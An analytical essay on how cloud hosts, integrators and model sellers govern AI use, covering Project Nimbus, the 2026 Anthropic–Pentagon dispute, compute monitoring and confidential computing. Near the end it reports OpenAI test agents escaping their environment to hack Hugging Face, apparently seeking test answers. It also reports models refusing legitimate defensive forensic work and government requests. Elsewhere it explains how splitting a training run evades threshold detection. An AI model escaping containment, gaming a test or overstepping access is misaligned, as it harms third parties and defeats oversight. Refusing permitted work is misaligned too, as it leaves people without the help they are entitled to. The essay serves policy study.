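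Before the bid, a Google lawyer warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Google told The Intercept that it had been clear about which terms govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed. The Finance Ministry would not release the adjusted terms, so outsiders cannot compare them with the public ones.

If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon made their most important human rights decision when they signed the contract. They could still close an account, but they would have to pay contractual penalties. The UN's commentary does not list such penalties among the factors to weigh before ending a business relationship, though the list is not exhaustive. A host could avoid much of this problem by keeping a narrow right to suspend service for grave abuses, with notice to the customer and a chance to respond. Israel might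 have chosen another supplier over such a term, but the host would not have promised in advance to tolerate whatever the customer did.

### Why critics distrust refusals by infrastructure companies

The main argument against this view comes from disputes over offensive websites. A social network can delete one post, but the company that hosts a website may have to take down the whole site.

Accountability also tends to weaken at the deeper layers. Users of a social network can often read its rules and appeal its decisions, but someone who loses access to a website because of a dispute between the site and its host may never learn who made the decision.

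Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from cyberattacks and also hosts some content, drew on this argument in a policy it published in August 2022. Under the policy, it will remove some kinds of content that it hosts, because it stores that content itself, but it will generally keep protecting a site it finds repellent, much as a fire brigade puts out fires in the homes of bad people. It said that after it dropped two extremist sites in earlier years, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own reasons back to it.

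Three days after publishing the policy, Cloudflare departed from the restraint it had argued for and blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had organised harassment campaigns. The company said that it faced an emergency and an immediate threat to human life.

In Israel, Microsoft made a distinction similar to Cloudflare's. It stopped providing storage and AI that it linked to the surveillance but kept protecting Israeli networks from attack. The distinction makes sense because security work mainly keeps intruders out of computers at places like hospitals and ministries, while the storage held the intercepted calls. It is imperfect because security also protects a surveillance archive from anyone who wants to expose it.

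Berger (2025), a doctoral researcher in law at Stanford, asks in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* how far such a refusal should extend. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, and not only to its use of Azure, should it also worry about an intelligence officer who analyses the calls in Excel or runs Windows? Berger also warns that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if those suppliers can cut them off. Companies would then lose whatever influence they had.

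A refusal can affect people the host never considered. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions have complicated the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. He has asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him.

Microsoft's decision was also less open than a public one would have been. The company was fair to give the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but it did not publicly name the unit it had cut off. It had promised to publish the review's factual findings, yet its five-page summary gives them only in general terms. Israelis who believe that the archive kept them safe and Palestinians whose calls it contained cannot judge from the summary whether Microsoft went too far or not far enough.

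### Continuing to serve is also a choice

Supporters of refusal reply that a host also makes a decision when it provides service. Microsoft had to decide whether to build the customised area, assign engineers to it and supply more storage as the archive grew. According to internal documents from 2023, the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It would be strange to call Microsoft's withdrawal an exercise of private power but treat the earlier decisions as neutral.

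This reply is strongest when the host knows what the customer is doing and gives it special help. It is much weaker for the carrier that connected the unit's bases to the internet. The carrier also chose to provide a service, but it gave the unit the same connection as other customers and probably did not know what the traffic contained.

The argument from content moderation also applies less well to surveillance than to websites. Refusing to store intercepted phone calls doesn't silence anyone or deprive readers of someone's writing, as removing a website does, and it may let the people in the recordings speak more freely. Microsoft's action was also less blunt than one would expect from the argument, since it disabled particular subscriptions and left the rest of the ministry's services running. Most hosts could do the same if a customer kept its projects in separate accounts.

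Companies make poor judges, as critics say, but courts and officials may be worse when the customer is a security agency. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and that officials are unlikely to question their colleagues' surveillance during a war. Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more data after failing to prevent the attack of 7 October. A foreign supplier may be one of the few organisations that can refuse to support such surveillance.

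Berger wants companies to publish clear policies, before a crisis, on which uses they will refuse. He also suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say when an American company cuts off a foreign security agency. Government involvement would make the decision more accountable to American voters, though not to the Israelis and Palestinians it affects most.

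## The view that the customer state should decide which uses are allowed

Others think that when the customer is an elected government, its laws and institutions should determine how it uses AI. In the moderate form of this view, a supplier may refuse to sell, but it may not sell a tool to an army and then choose which lawful operations the army can use it for. The same rule would apply to the model's maker, the integrator and the cloud host.

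### The case for leaving it to the state

Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly or spies on them, and legislators can question its ministers and cut their budgets. The public does not elect a cloud company's board, and the board does not have to explain itself to the family of a soldier who died because a tool stopped working.

Suppose a warship's crew uses AI to sort radar contacts and has 90 seconds to decide whether one of them is a missile. If the supplier has the right to suspend the tool whenever it believes the navy has broken its terms, the captain cannot be sure the tool will be available. Even if the supplier has good motives and never uses that right, the navy would still have to train its crews on a second system.

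The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in court on the US government's behalf that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create a risk to operations even if it does not intend sabotage.

Someone also has to interpret a supplier's terms. A ban on autonomous killing plainly covers a drone that selects and shoots people by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles and could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake. The navy and the supplier might disagree in good faith, and it would be odd to let the company make the final decision when it sees little of the battle.

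This argument is strong against a supplier that interferes during an operation, but weaker against one that states its limits before the sale, because the government can then buy from someone else.

The argument also relies on the law being adequate. Legislators may have let an agency read citizens' public posts because the agency never had enough analysts to read them all. AI removes that practical limit, so lawful surveillance could become much wider than the legislators expected.

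### The "any lawful use" demand

In 2026 these arguments were central to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

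American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies accepted terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to let it and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

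Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that the company was essential to it.

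Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. Within days, the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors, and officials were to write it into current and future contracts.

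### How the dispute reached Palantir and the clouds

Palantir, a defence contractor, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, a digital mission control platform that the US military was using in its campaign in Iran. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the designation meant Anthropic had to stop working with Palantir, including on Maven. Palantir therefore faced replacing a working part of its product during the campaign because its supplier and its customer were in a dispute.

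Claude was hard to replace quickly. Until shortly before the dispute, it had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and the military was still using it in Iran operations after the supply chain risk designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in May that the Department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

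Hegseth's announcement went further than Maven. Read literally, it would have made a cloud company choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even if the company sold Claude only to hospitals. Microsoft concluded within a week that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

By then the announcement had affected civilian work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

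### An integrator between two contracts

"Any lawful use" clauses are a particular problem for defence integrators, which have contracts with both the model's maker and the military. An integrator might license a model on terms that forbid autonomous killing, then promise the Department any lawful use of the finished product. If the Department then asks the integrator to connect the model to a weapon that selects its own targets, the integrator has to break one of the two contracts.

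The integrator should therefore compare the two sets of terms before signing and tell the Department about any restriction it cannot remove. It should also design the product so that the model can be replaced, though a customer may not want to pay for this until something goes wrong.

Integrators also carry messages between the two sides. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive commented to one of the Department's operational software suppliers about the use of Claude. The Department took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. Lin found no evidence of what the concern was or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. An integrator that hears such a comment should ask the model's maker for a clear written answer, so that its customer doesn't have to guess.

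The Department also accused Anthropic of seeking an "approval role" in operations. Michael later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a company during a battle. An exception that both sides had defined in advance would have been better for everyone, including the integrator.

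### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces covers the military's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers federal agencies more generally, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it.

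On 27 August 2026 Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
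| What kind of conduct counts? | Sabotage or other subversion, which Lin read as covert acts | Sabotage or other manipulation, which need not be secret or malicious |
| Why did the Department act? | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department thought essential |
| Did the Department treat Anthropic fairly? | No, because it acted before giving notice and showed no urgent reason to | Yes, because it gave prompt notice and then a fair chance to respond |

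The majority's argument depended on the ordinary meanings of words. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a supplier's actions could make it a risk, whatever its reasons.

Katsas pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's conclusion that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks.

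Lin saw less danger in similar facts. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic could not see the Department's requests to Claude and could not alter or shut down a model already on the Department's systems. The Department and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it.

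The Department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. So the fear of losing a tool in mid-battle applies more to some intermediaries than to Anthropic, because a company that runs the computers or the software platform may be able to stop a service that the model's maker can no longer reach.

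Other evidence made Lin doubt the Department's motives. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Department's rules gave that job to its intelligence under secretary. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently, since it is easier to call an American contractor "any person" than "an adversary". The wording does not explain their disagreement about free speech, where they considered largely the same events but reached opposite conclusions about why the Department had acted.

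Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition would make a contractor a certain threat merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considered unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

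The majority was right that a tool which won't work can harm an army even if nobody intended harm. But an army can normally avoid that harm by not buying the tool, and Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

The Department's best reply was that it can decline to buy Claude directly, but its ordinary purchasing powers do not adequately control what its contractors put inside their products. Lin answered that procurement rules already seem to have ways of dealing with risky subcontractors, and that she found no explanation in the record of why these were inadequate. If she is right, the Department could have protected itself without calling Anthropic a security risk.

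Some people with military experience also oppose the view that the state should decide. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

### What contractors cannot tell

CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains that the D.C. Circuit turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers. It says companies that want to work with the military now face more uncertainty and risk.

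The complaint has some force, because nearly every supplier keeps some power to deny service. AWS's standard contract, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately over a security risk. Before excluding a supplier under the 2018 law, an agency head must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. An ordinary suspension clause should therefore seldom lead to exclusion. But a cloud company has no list of the restrictions the Department considers unreasonable, and may learn which ones they are only when negotiations fail.

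Contractors also have trouble telling how far a ban extends. Suppose an integrator uses Claude in three ways:

- **A mission-planning product for the Department.** The ban covers this.
- **A triage assistant for a civilian hospital.** The integrator can keep selling it. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that the 2018 law barred Anthropic's products only from the Department's contracts for covered systems.
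- **Code that its programmers wrote with Claude's help, inside a defence product.** This is much less clear. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product".

The integrator could avoid the uncertainty by dropping Claude everywhere, but the hospital would then lose its assistant because of a rule about military systems. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Claude everywhere, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

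Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. That would weaken the main argument for leaving decisions to the state, because voters can hold a government responsible for its use of AI only if they hear about it, and suppliers' public objections are one of the few ways they might.

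The outcomes of both cases could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, noting that it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision.

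For now, the September ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin rejected the broader attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### When the host answers to another government

A government that rents from a foreign host cannot fully decide how it uses AI, because the host must also obey the government of its own country. Suppose a European country runs its ambulance dispatch on an American cloud. During a trade dispute, the US government orders American companies to stop serving that country's public bodies. The European country's parliament did not approve this order and cannot repeal it. The cloud company may want to continue the service, but it could face penalties in the United States if it does.

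This example is invented, but the Anthropic dispute shows how fast such an order could work. Several American agencies began dropping Claude within hours of a social media post by President Trump. Those agencies were part of his own government, so the episode does not show that he could order the same thing for foreign customers.

The US government already has some relevant powers. Its export controls limit Chinese-owned companies' ability to rent advanced chips, even in other countries. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the government might also force a company to supply it. If computing power were scarce in a war, an American host might have to serve the Pentagon before a foreign ministry.

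Foreign governments could use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning against the American cloud companies that sell to them. The 2018 law does not apply to a European defence ministry's purchases, but the ministry could make the same argument. If a supplier is a risk because it can deny a service, whatever its motives, then so is any American host that would have to obey a US government order to cut off service.

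Michael's remedy for the Pentagon was to use more than one supplier. This helps a foreign government less, because the three largest clouds are all American. Using both AWS and Microsoft would protect an ambulance service if one company refused to serve it, but not if the US government ordered both to stop serving it.

A contract gives the customer state only limited protection. Under Project Nimbus, Israel reportedly got Google and Amazon to promise not to restrict its use of their clouds. A host that withdraws despite such a promise may have to pay, but the promise does not exempt it from its own country's law.

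A government could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no supplier could withdraw it. It would need skilled staff, and it might still depend on American chips to replace worn-out machines. This would be too expensive for most services. A sensible compromise would be to keep a tested local fallback for the few services that cannot stop, such as ambulance dispatch, and rent models for the rest.

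The principle that the customer state should decide does not settle what a host should do when its customer and its own government give it opposite orders. The host will probably obey its own government, which can prosecute its executives. It should therefore tell foreign public customers, before they sign, which governments could order it to stop serving them. If such an order comes, it should give them as much notice and help with moving to another host as the law allows.

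## What an intermediary can see and stop

Whether an intermediary can recognise the customer or the abuse depends on the firm and the harm. People who want intermediaries to screen customers or refuse abusers assume that they can, while supporters of neutral carriage and immunity often assume that they can't.

### The signals at each layer

| Firm | Who is the customer? | Is someone training a very large model? | Is someone misusing a finished model? |
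|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Knows its own subscriber | May notice large transfers between data centres | Can rarely tell, because encryption hides the messages |
| Data-centre owner | Knows its tenant | Sees heavy, steady power use | Can't tell |
| Compute host | Knows who pays, though perhaps not who owns the payer | Can usually tell if the whole run is on its machines | Can rarely tell |
| Seller of model access | Knows the account holder, though perhaps not the end user | Seldom relevant, because customers mostly use models that already exist | Can check prompts and answers |
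| Integrator | Knows the customer and the purpose of the product | Knows about any training it does itself | Can often read prompts and answers in context |

A carrier could not tell from the hospital's traffic whether the assistant had told a patient to call an ambulance or to go to bed.

A data-centre owner can tell from the electricity meter that a tenant is computing heavily. BLOOM, a language model trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But a climate simulation may draw power as steadily as AI training does, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would produce false alarms.

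Companies that sell access to a model see much more. They count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in every request and can link requests to an account, but they may not keep the content for long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports from company documents that OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can exclude their content from the logs or have OpenAI retain no data. If the woman's family complained two months after the bad advice, the seller might no longer have the conversation. The integrator might still have a copy if the hospital had allowed it to keep records.

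### How to recognise a training run

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work on one calculation. They run under heavy load for weeks and constantly exchange results. Chips used to answer users' questions usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day.

A host can measure power use, network traffic, and how heavily the chips and their memory are used without opening the customer's files. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training from these measurements. According to Ansari, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model.

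Even with that accuracy, the host would have to check some jobs by hand. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 other jobs. Staff could check those 68 jobs by hand, so the method would be workable for a host with few large customers.

A customer who wants to hide a training run poses a harder problem. They could mix other calculations into the run to change its power use and traffic, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software detects training disguised this way. Even when the software does detect training, it can't show whether the model will be dangerous.

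### One training run on three hosts

Suppose a developer rents 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. The host can estimate the size of the run with a simple formula:

total operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so at the H100's top speed of 990 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, the run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

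The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This run exceeds that threshold at 40% utilisation but not at 30%, so the computing bill alone would not show whether it crossed the threshold. H100s already contain counters that could help determine this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering.

Now suppose the developer divides the run equally among three hosts.

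| | One host | Each of three hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Chip-hours | 8.64 million | 2.88 million |
| Power the chips draw at full load, at 700 watts each | 4.2 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU's line? | Yes | No |

Each host sees a large customer that is probably training a model, but the computation on that host's machines is less than half the legal threshold. The hosts would have to combine their records to find the total. If the developer rented through three companies with different names, the hosts would also need to know who owned each company.

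The carriers that connect the three sites might not notice anything odd either. Some newer training methods let distant groups of chips work mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally. INTELLECT-1, a training run that used such a method, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If a site sent a full copy of a 10-billion-parameter model each time, at two bytes per parameter, it would send 20 gigabytes, which averages about 70 megabits a second over the 38 minutes. Three households streaming high-resolution films use roughly the same amount.

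A developer that splits a training run to keep it secret might have to accept a weaker model. It is unclear whether methods for splitting a run can match training in a single large cluster. Start-ups have used them for models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

Egan and Heim's proposal included a partial remedy, in which hosts would set warnings at fractions of the threshold. A warning at a quarter of the EU's threshold, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, would alert all three hosts in this example. With five hosts, each share would be just under that level and trigger no warning. A lower warning level would catch that too, but would also flag more ordinary customers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised even BLOOM's much smaller training run as 58 separate jobs.

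A capacity limit is harder to avoid this way. Each 2,000-chip share would be far above the American export rule's limit of about 760 H100s, so each host would need a licence if the customer had a Chinese parent company. The developer would need at least eight hosts to get each share under that limit.

### Why the use of a finished model is harder to classify

A host that sees only chips and electricity can tell almost nothing about how a model is being used, because a trained model does much the same arithmetic when it writes a poem as when it writes a letter to trick a pensioner out of her savings. Many harmful uses also need little hardware. One rented server running a modest open-weight model could send thousands of such letters.

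Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can remove the model's safeguards, and it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. For the 6,000-chip run, 1% is 86,400 chip-hours, or 100 chips running for 36 days. To the host, this would look like an ordinary project from a medium-sized customer.

Companies can also make an existing model more capable by giving it more time to reason or letting it try a problem many times. This extra computation doesn't count towards a threshold on training. It may make training and use look more alike to the host, so software that tells them apart well today could become less reliable.

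Some misuse might still show up as unusually heavy computing use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of searching software for security flaws, which benefits from a great deal of computing. A sudden rise in a customer's use could be a clue, but a legitimate security company would produce the same rise. Goemans and colleagues are also unsure whether such heavy use will remain unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

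They think combining several signals is more promising. Suppose an unverified customer's computing use jumps twentyfold on the same day that an automated filter flags possible work on a pathogen. Either signal alone might have an innocent explanation, but together they could justify looking at that customer's recent requests. If the customer were a verified vaccine laboratory, the host could reasonably leave the requests unread.

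This kind of check works best for a company that sells access to a model. Such a company could keep only the few logs that a very precise filter flags. Goemans and colleagues say that checking content might need technical advances when customers run their own model on rented machines, and they question whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or commercially viable.

### The 2026 assessments

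In April, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and cloud hosts. In September, he rated another 20 that apply to finished models. The table gives the main examples.

| Rating | Hardware and hosting (April) | Use of finished models (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Billing and usage records; recognising training when the customer cooperates; rough power monitoring; inspections; suspending accounts | Counting tokens; identifying account holders; filtering answers; limiting or ending access |
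| Needs more engineering | Identity checks that work across hosts; recognising disguised training; locating chips with software | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware; classifying requests by the parts of a model they activate |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches inside chips | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for every answer |
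| Speculative | Training that starts only after several parties approve it cryptographically; networking limits built into chips | Monitoring the energy used by each request |

The methods available now mostly use data that companies already collect for billing, preventing abuse or managing their machines. The less developed methods have to work even when somebody is trying to cheat. A tamper-resistant counter, for instance, might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread as customers replace old chips. Mathematical proofs of a model's answers work for small models, but would make a frontier model far too slow and expensive. Nobody has built a prototype of the system for joint approval of training, and its designers would have to decide what happens when one of the parties doesn't respond.

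For finished models, Ansari put 15 of the 20 methods in the top category, which means only that some commercial version of the basic technology exists. He separately judged how well each method would work against different users. He found 13 of the 20 adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a more capable user, and three against one with the resources of a state.

None of the methods was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, and 17 were plainly inadequate. Most of them rely on the model's operator to keep accurate logs and leave the filters on, but a security service running its own copy could falsify the logs and remove the filters. For the gravest abuses that human rights groups worry about, the host may therefore have to rely on what it learns outside the system, as Microsoft did with its own bills and emails about the Israeli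 defence ministry.

Both sets of ratings are one person's informed judgements, based largely on published research and, for finished models, on companies' descriptions of their own products. A second rater scored seven of the September methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

Goemans and colleagues are more cautious about monitoring finished models in the cloud. They wrote in June that nobody had yet studied its commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would have to do some of this monitoring, but their doubts fit what is known about the signals.

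### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing closes most of that gap by having the chip keep the work in a protected area that the host's staff and software can't read. Before sending anything, the customer requests a signed report from the chip on its hardware and software. If the report matches what the customer expected, they release the key to the data.

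This would suit a hospital that wants to use a rented model without trusting everyone at the cloud company. A dishonest employee couldn't browse the patients' records, and a government that ordered the host to hand over the machine's contents would get only encrypted data. But attackers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier versions, and someone with physical access can sometimes learn secrets from small changes in a chip's power use.

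With confidential computing, the host still knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can still close the account. But it can't examine the contents of the machine, even after a serious complaint. If a victim reported that a customer was running a voice-cloning fraud, the host would have to judge the evidence she sent or ask the customer for evidence.

If a law punished hosts for what they knew, some might sell confidential computing partly so that they could truthfully say they had seen nothing. Banning the technology for this reason would be unwise, because it protects patients, but lawmakers could make sure that hosts still had to check identities, keep usage records and respond to complaints.

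Heim and colleagues hoped the same technology would also let developers prove facts about a training run, but that is still some way off. In April, Ansari reported that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, so developers cannot use them to prove much about a frontier training run, though Nvidia had indicated that wider support would come.

Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one, and the obstacle is mainly commercial. Google and Amazon already offer protected machines, but Ansari's September assessment found that none of the four major model services he studied let customers verify that their requests ran on one.

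### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 provides evidence of what several firms in a chain could see and stop. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face is an intermediary because it hosts models and datasets for others, but in this case it was also the victim. It therefore had a stronger reason to look for harmful activity than a host whose customer is harming someone else, and it could search its own systems freely.

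The agents began on 9 July and stopped on the 13th, according to Forlini's timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). They were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday the 11th. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and raised the alarm. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

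Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its machines, but not who had sent them. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether that model ran on a company's service or on the attacker's own computers. It called outside investigators and the police, but not the company that could switch the agents off, because it didn't know which company that was.

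Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that OpenAI's staff found evidence of the attack in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on the 20th. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but that Hugging Face had stopped it and begun containment before the two companies made contact.

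Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic's safeguards had the full text of Hugging Face's requests but still couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Even a firm that sees content may need to know who the customer is to judge what the content is for.

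Hugging Face could shut off everything under its control. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. This protected Hugging Face, but the agents were running at OpenAI, which later deactivated the unreleased model involved.

The agents also used Modal Labs, a compute host. A Modal customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code, and the agents ran some of theirs there. Modal's technology chief told Axios that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way" (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal could have closed the service at once if told about the problem, but it had little reason to suspect one, because the code was running in a genuine customer's account and customers rent the machines to run code.

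The agents used four accounts on four outside services. One service relayed their traffic, another stored data, and the agents only looked at the other two. They also used public websites to share text and take screenshots. Each of these services could see only part of what the agents did, just as each of the three hosts that share a training run can see only part of the run.

OpenAI was in the best position to see the whole attack, and it had received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, 12 days before the attack began. The staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The monitoring had worked, so a legal duty to install it would have added little.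 A rule requiring staff to pause a test after such an alert until someone could explain it might have prevented the intrusion.

A way to trace the agents to their operator would also have helped Hugging Face. Goemans and colleagues mention unique identifiers for AI agents as one possibility. If these agents had carried one, Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI during the attack instead of hearing from it a week later. But agents capable of escaping a test environment might also have removed the identifier, so the receiving company would need a way to refuse traffic without one.

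## Whether withdrawing service prevents the harm

A host that closes an abusive customer's account may still fail to stop the abuse, because the customer can rent from someone else. Suppose a gang uses a rented server to clone people's voices and trick their grandparents into sending money, and the host closes its account on a Monday. If the gang gives up, the host has prevented the later frauds. If the gang needs three weeks to set up elsewhere, the host has delayed them, and some of the grandparents may have heard a warning by then. If the gang keeps a copy of its software with a second host and resumes calling that evening, the host has only moved the fraud to another provider.

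Withdrawing service can also produce a mix of these results. Half the gang might give up while the rest move to a host that ignores complaints, which would make them harder to stop next time.

### What gives a supplier leverage

A supplier's leverage comes from what the customer would lose by leaving. Suppose a police force runs facial recognition on a rented cloud, and the host demands that a judge approve each search. Moving to another host would cost the force $2 million and take four months. The force will probably accept the demand unless searching without a judge's approval is worth more to it than the money and the delay. The host has much less leverage if a competitor offers to pay for the move or if the force can run the software on its own computers, and more if every other host makes the same demand.

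Competitors may provide a service that one company refuses or withdraws. Google and Amazon reportedly won Project Nimbus partly because they accepted terms that Microsoft would not, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon after Microsoft cut it off.

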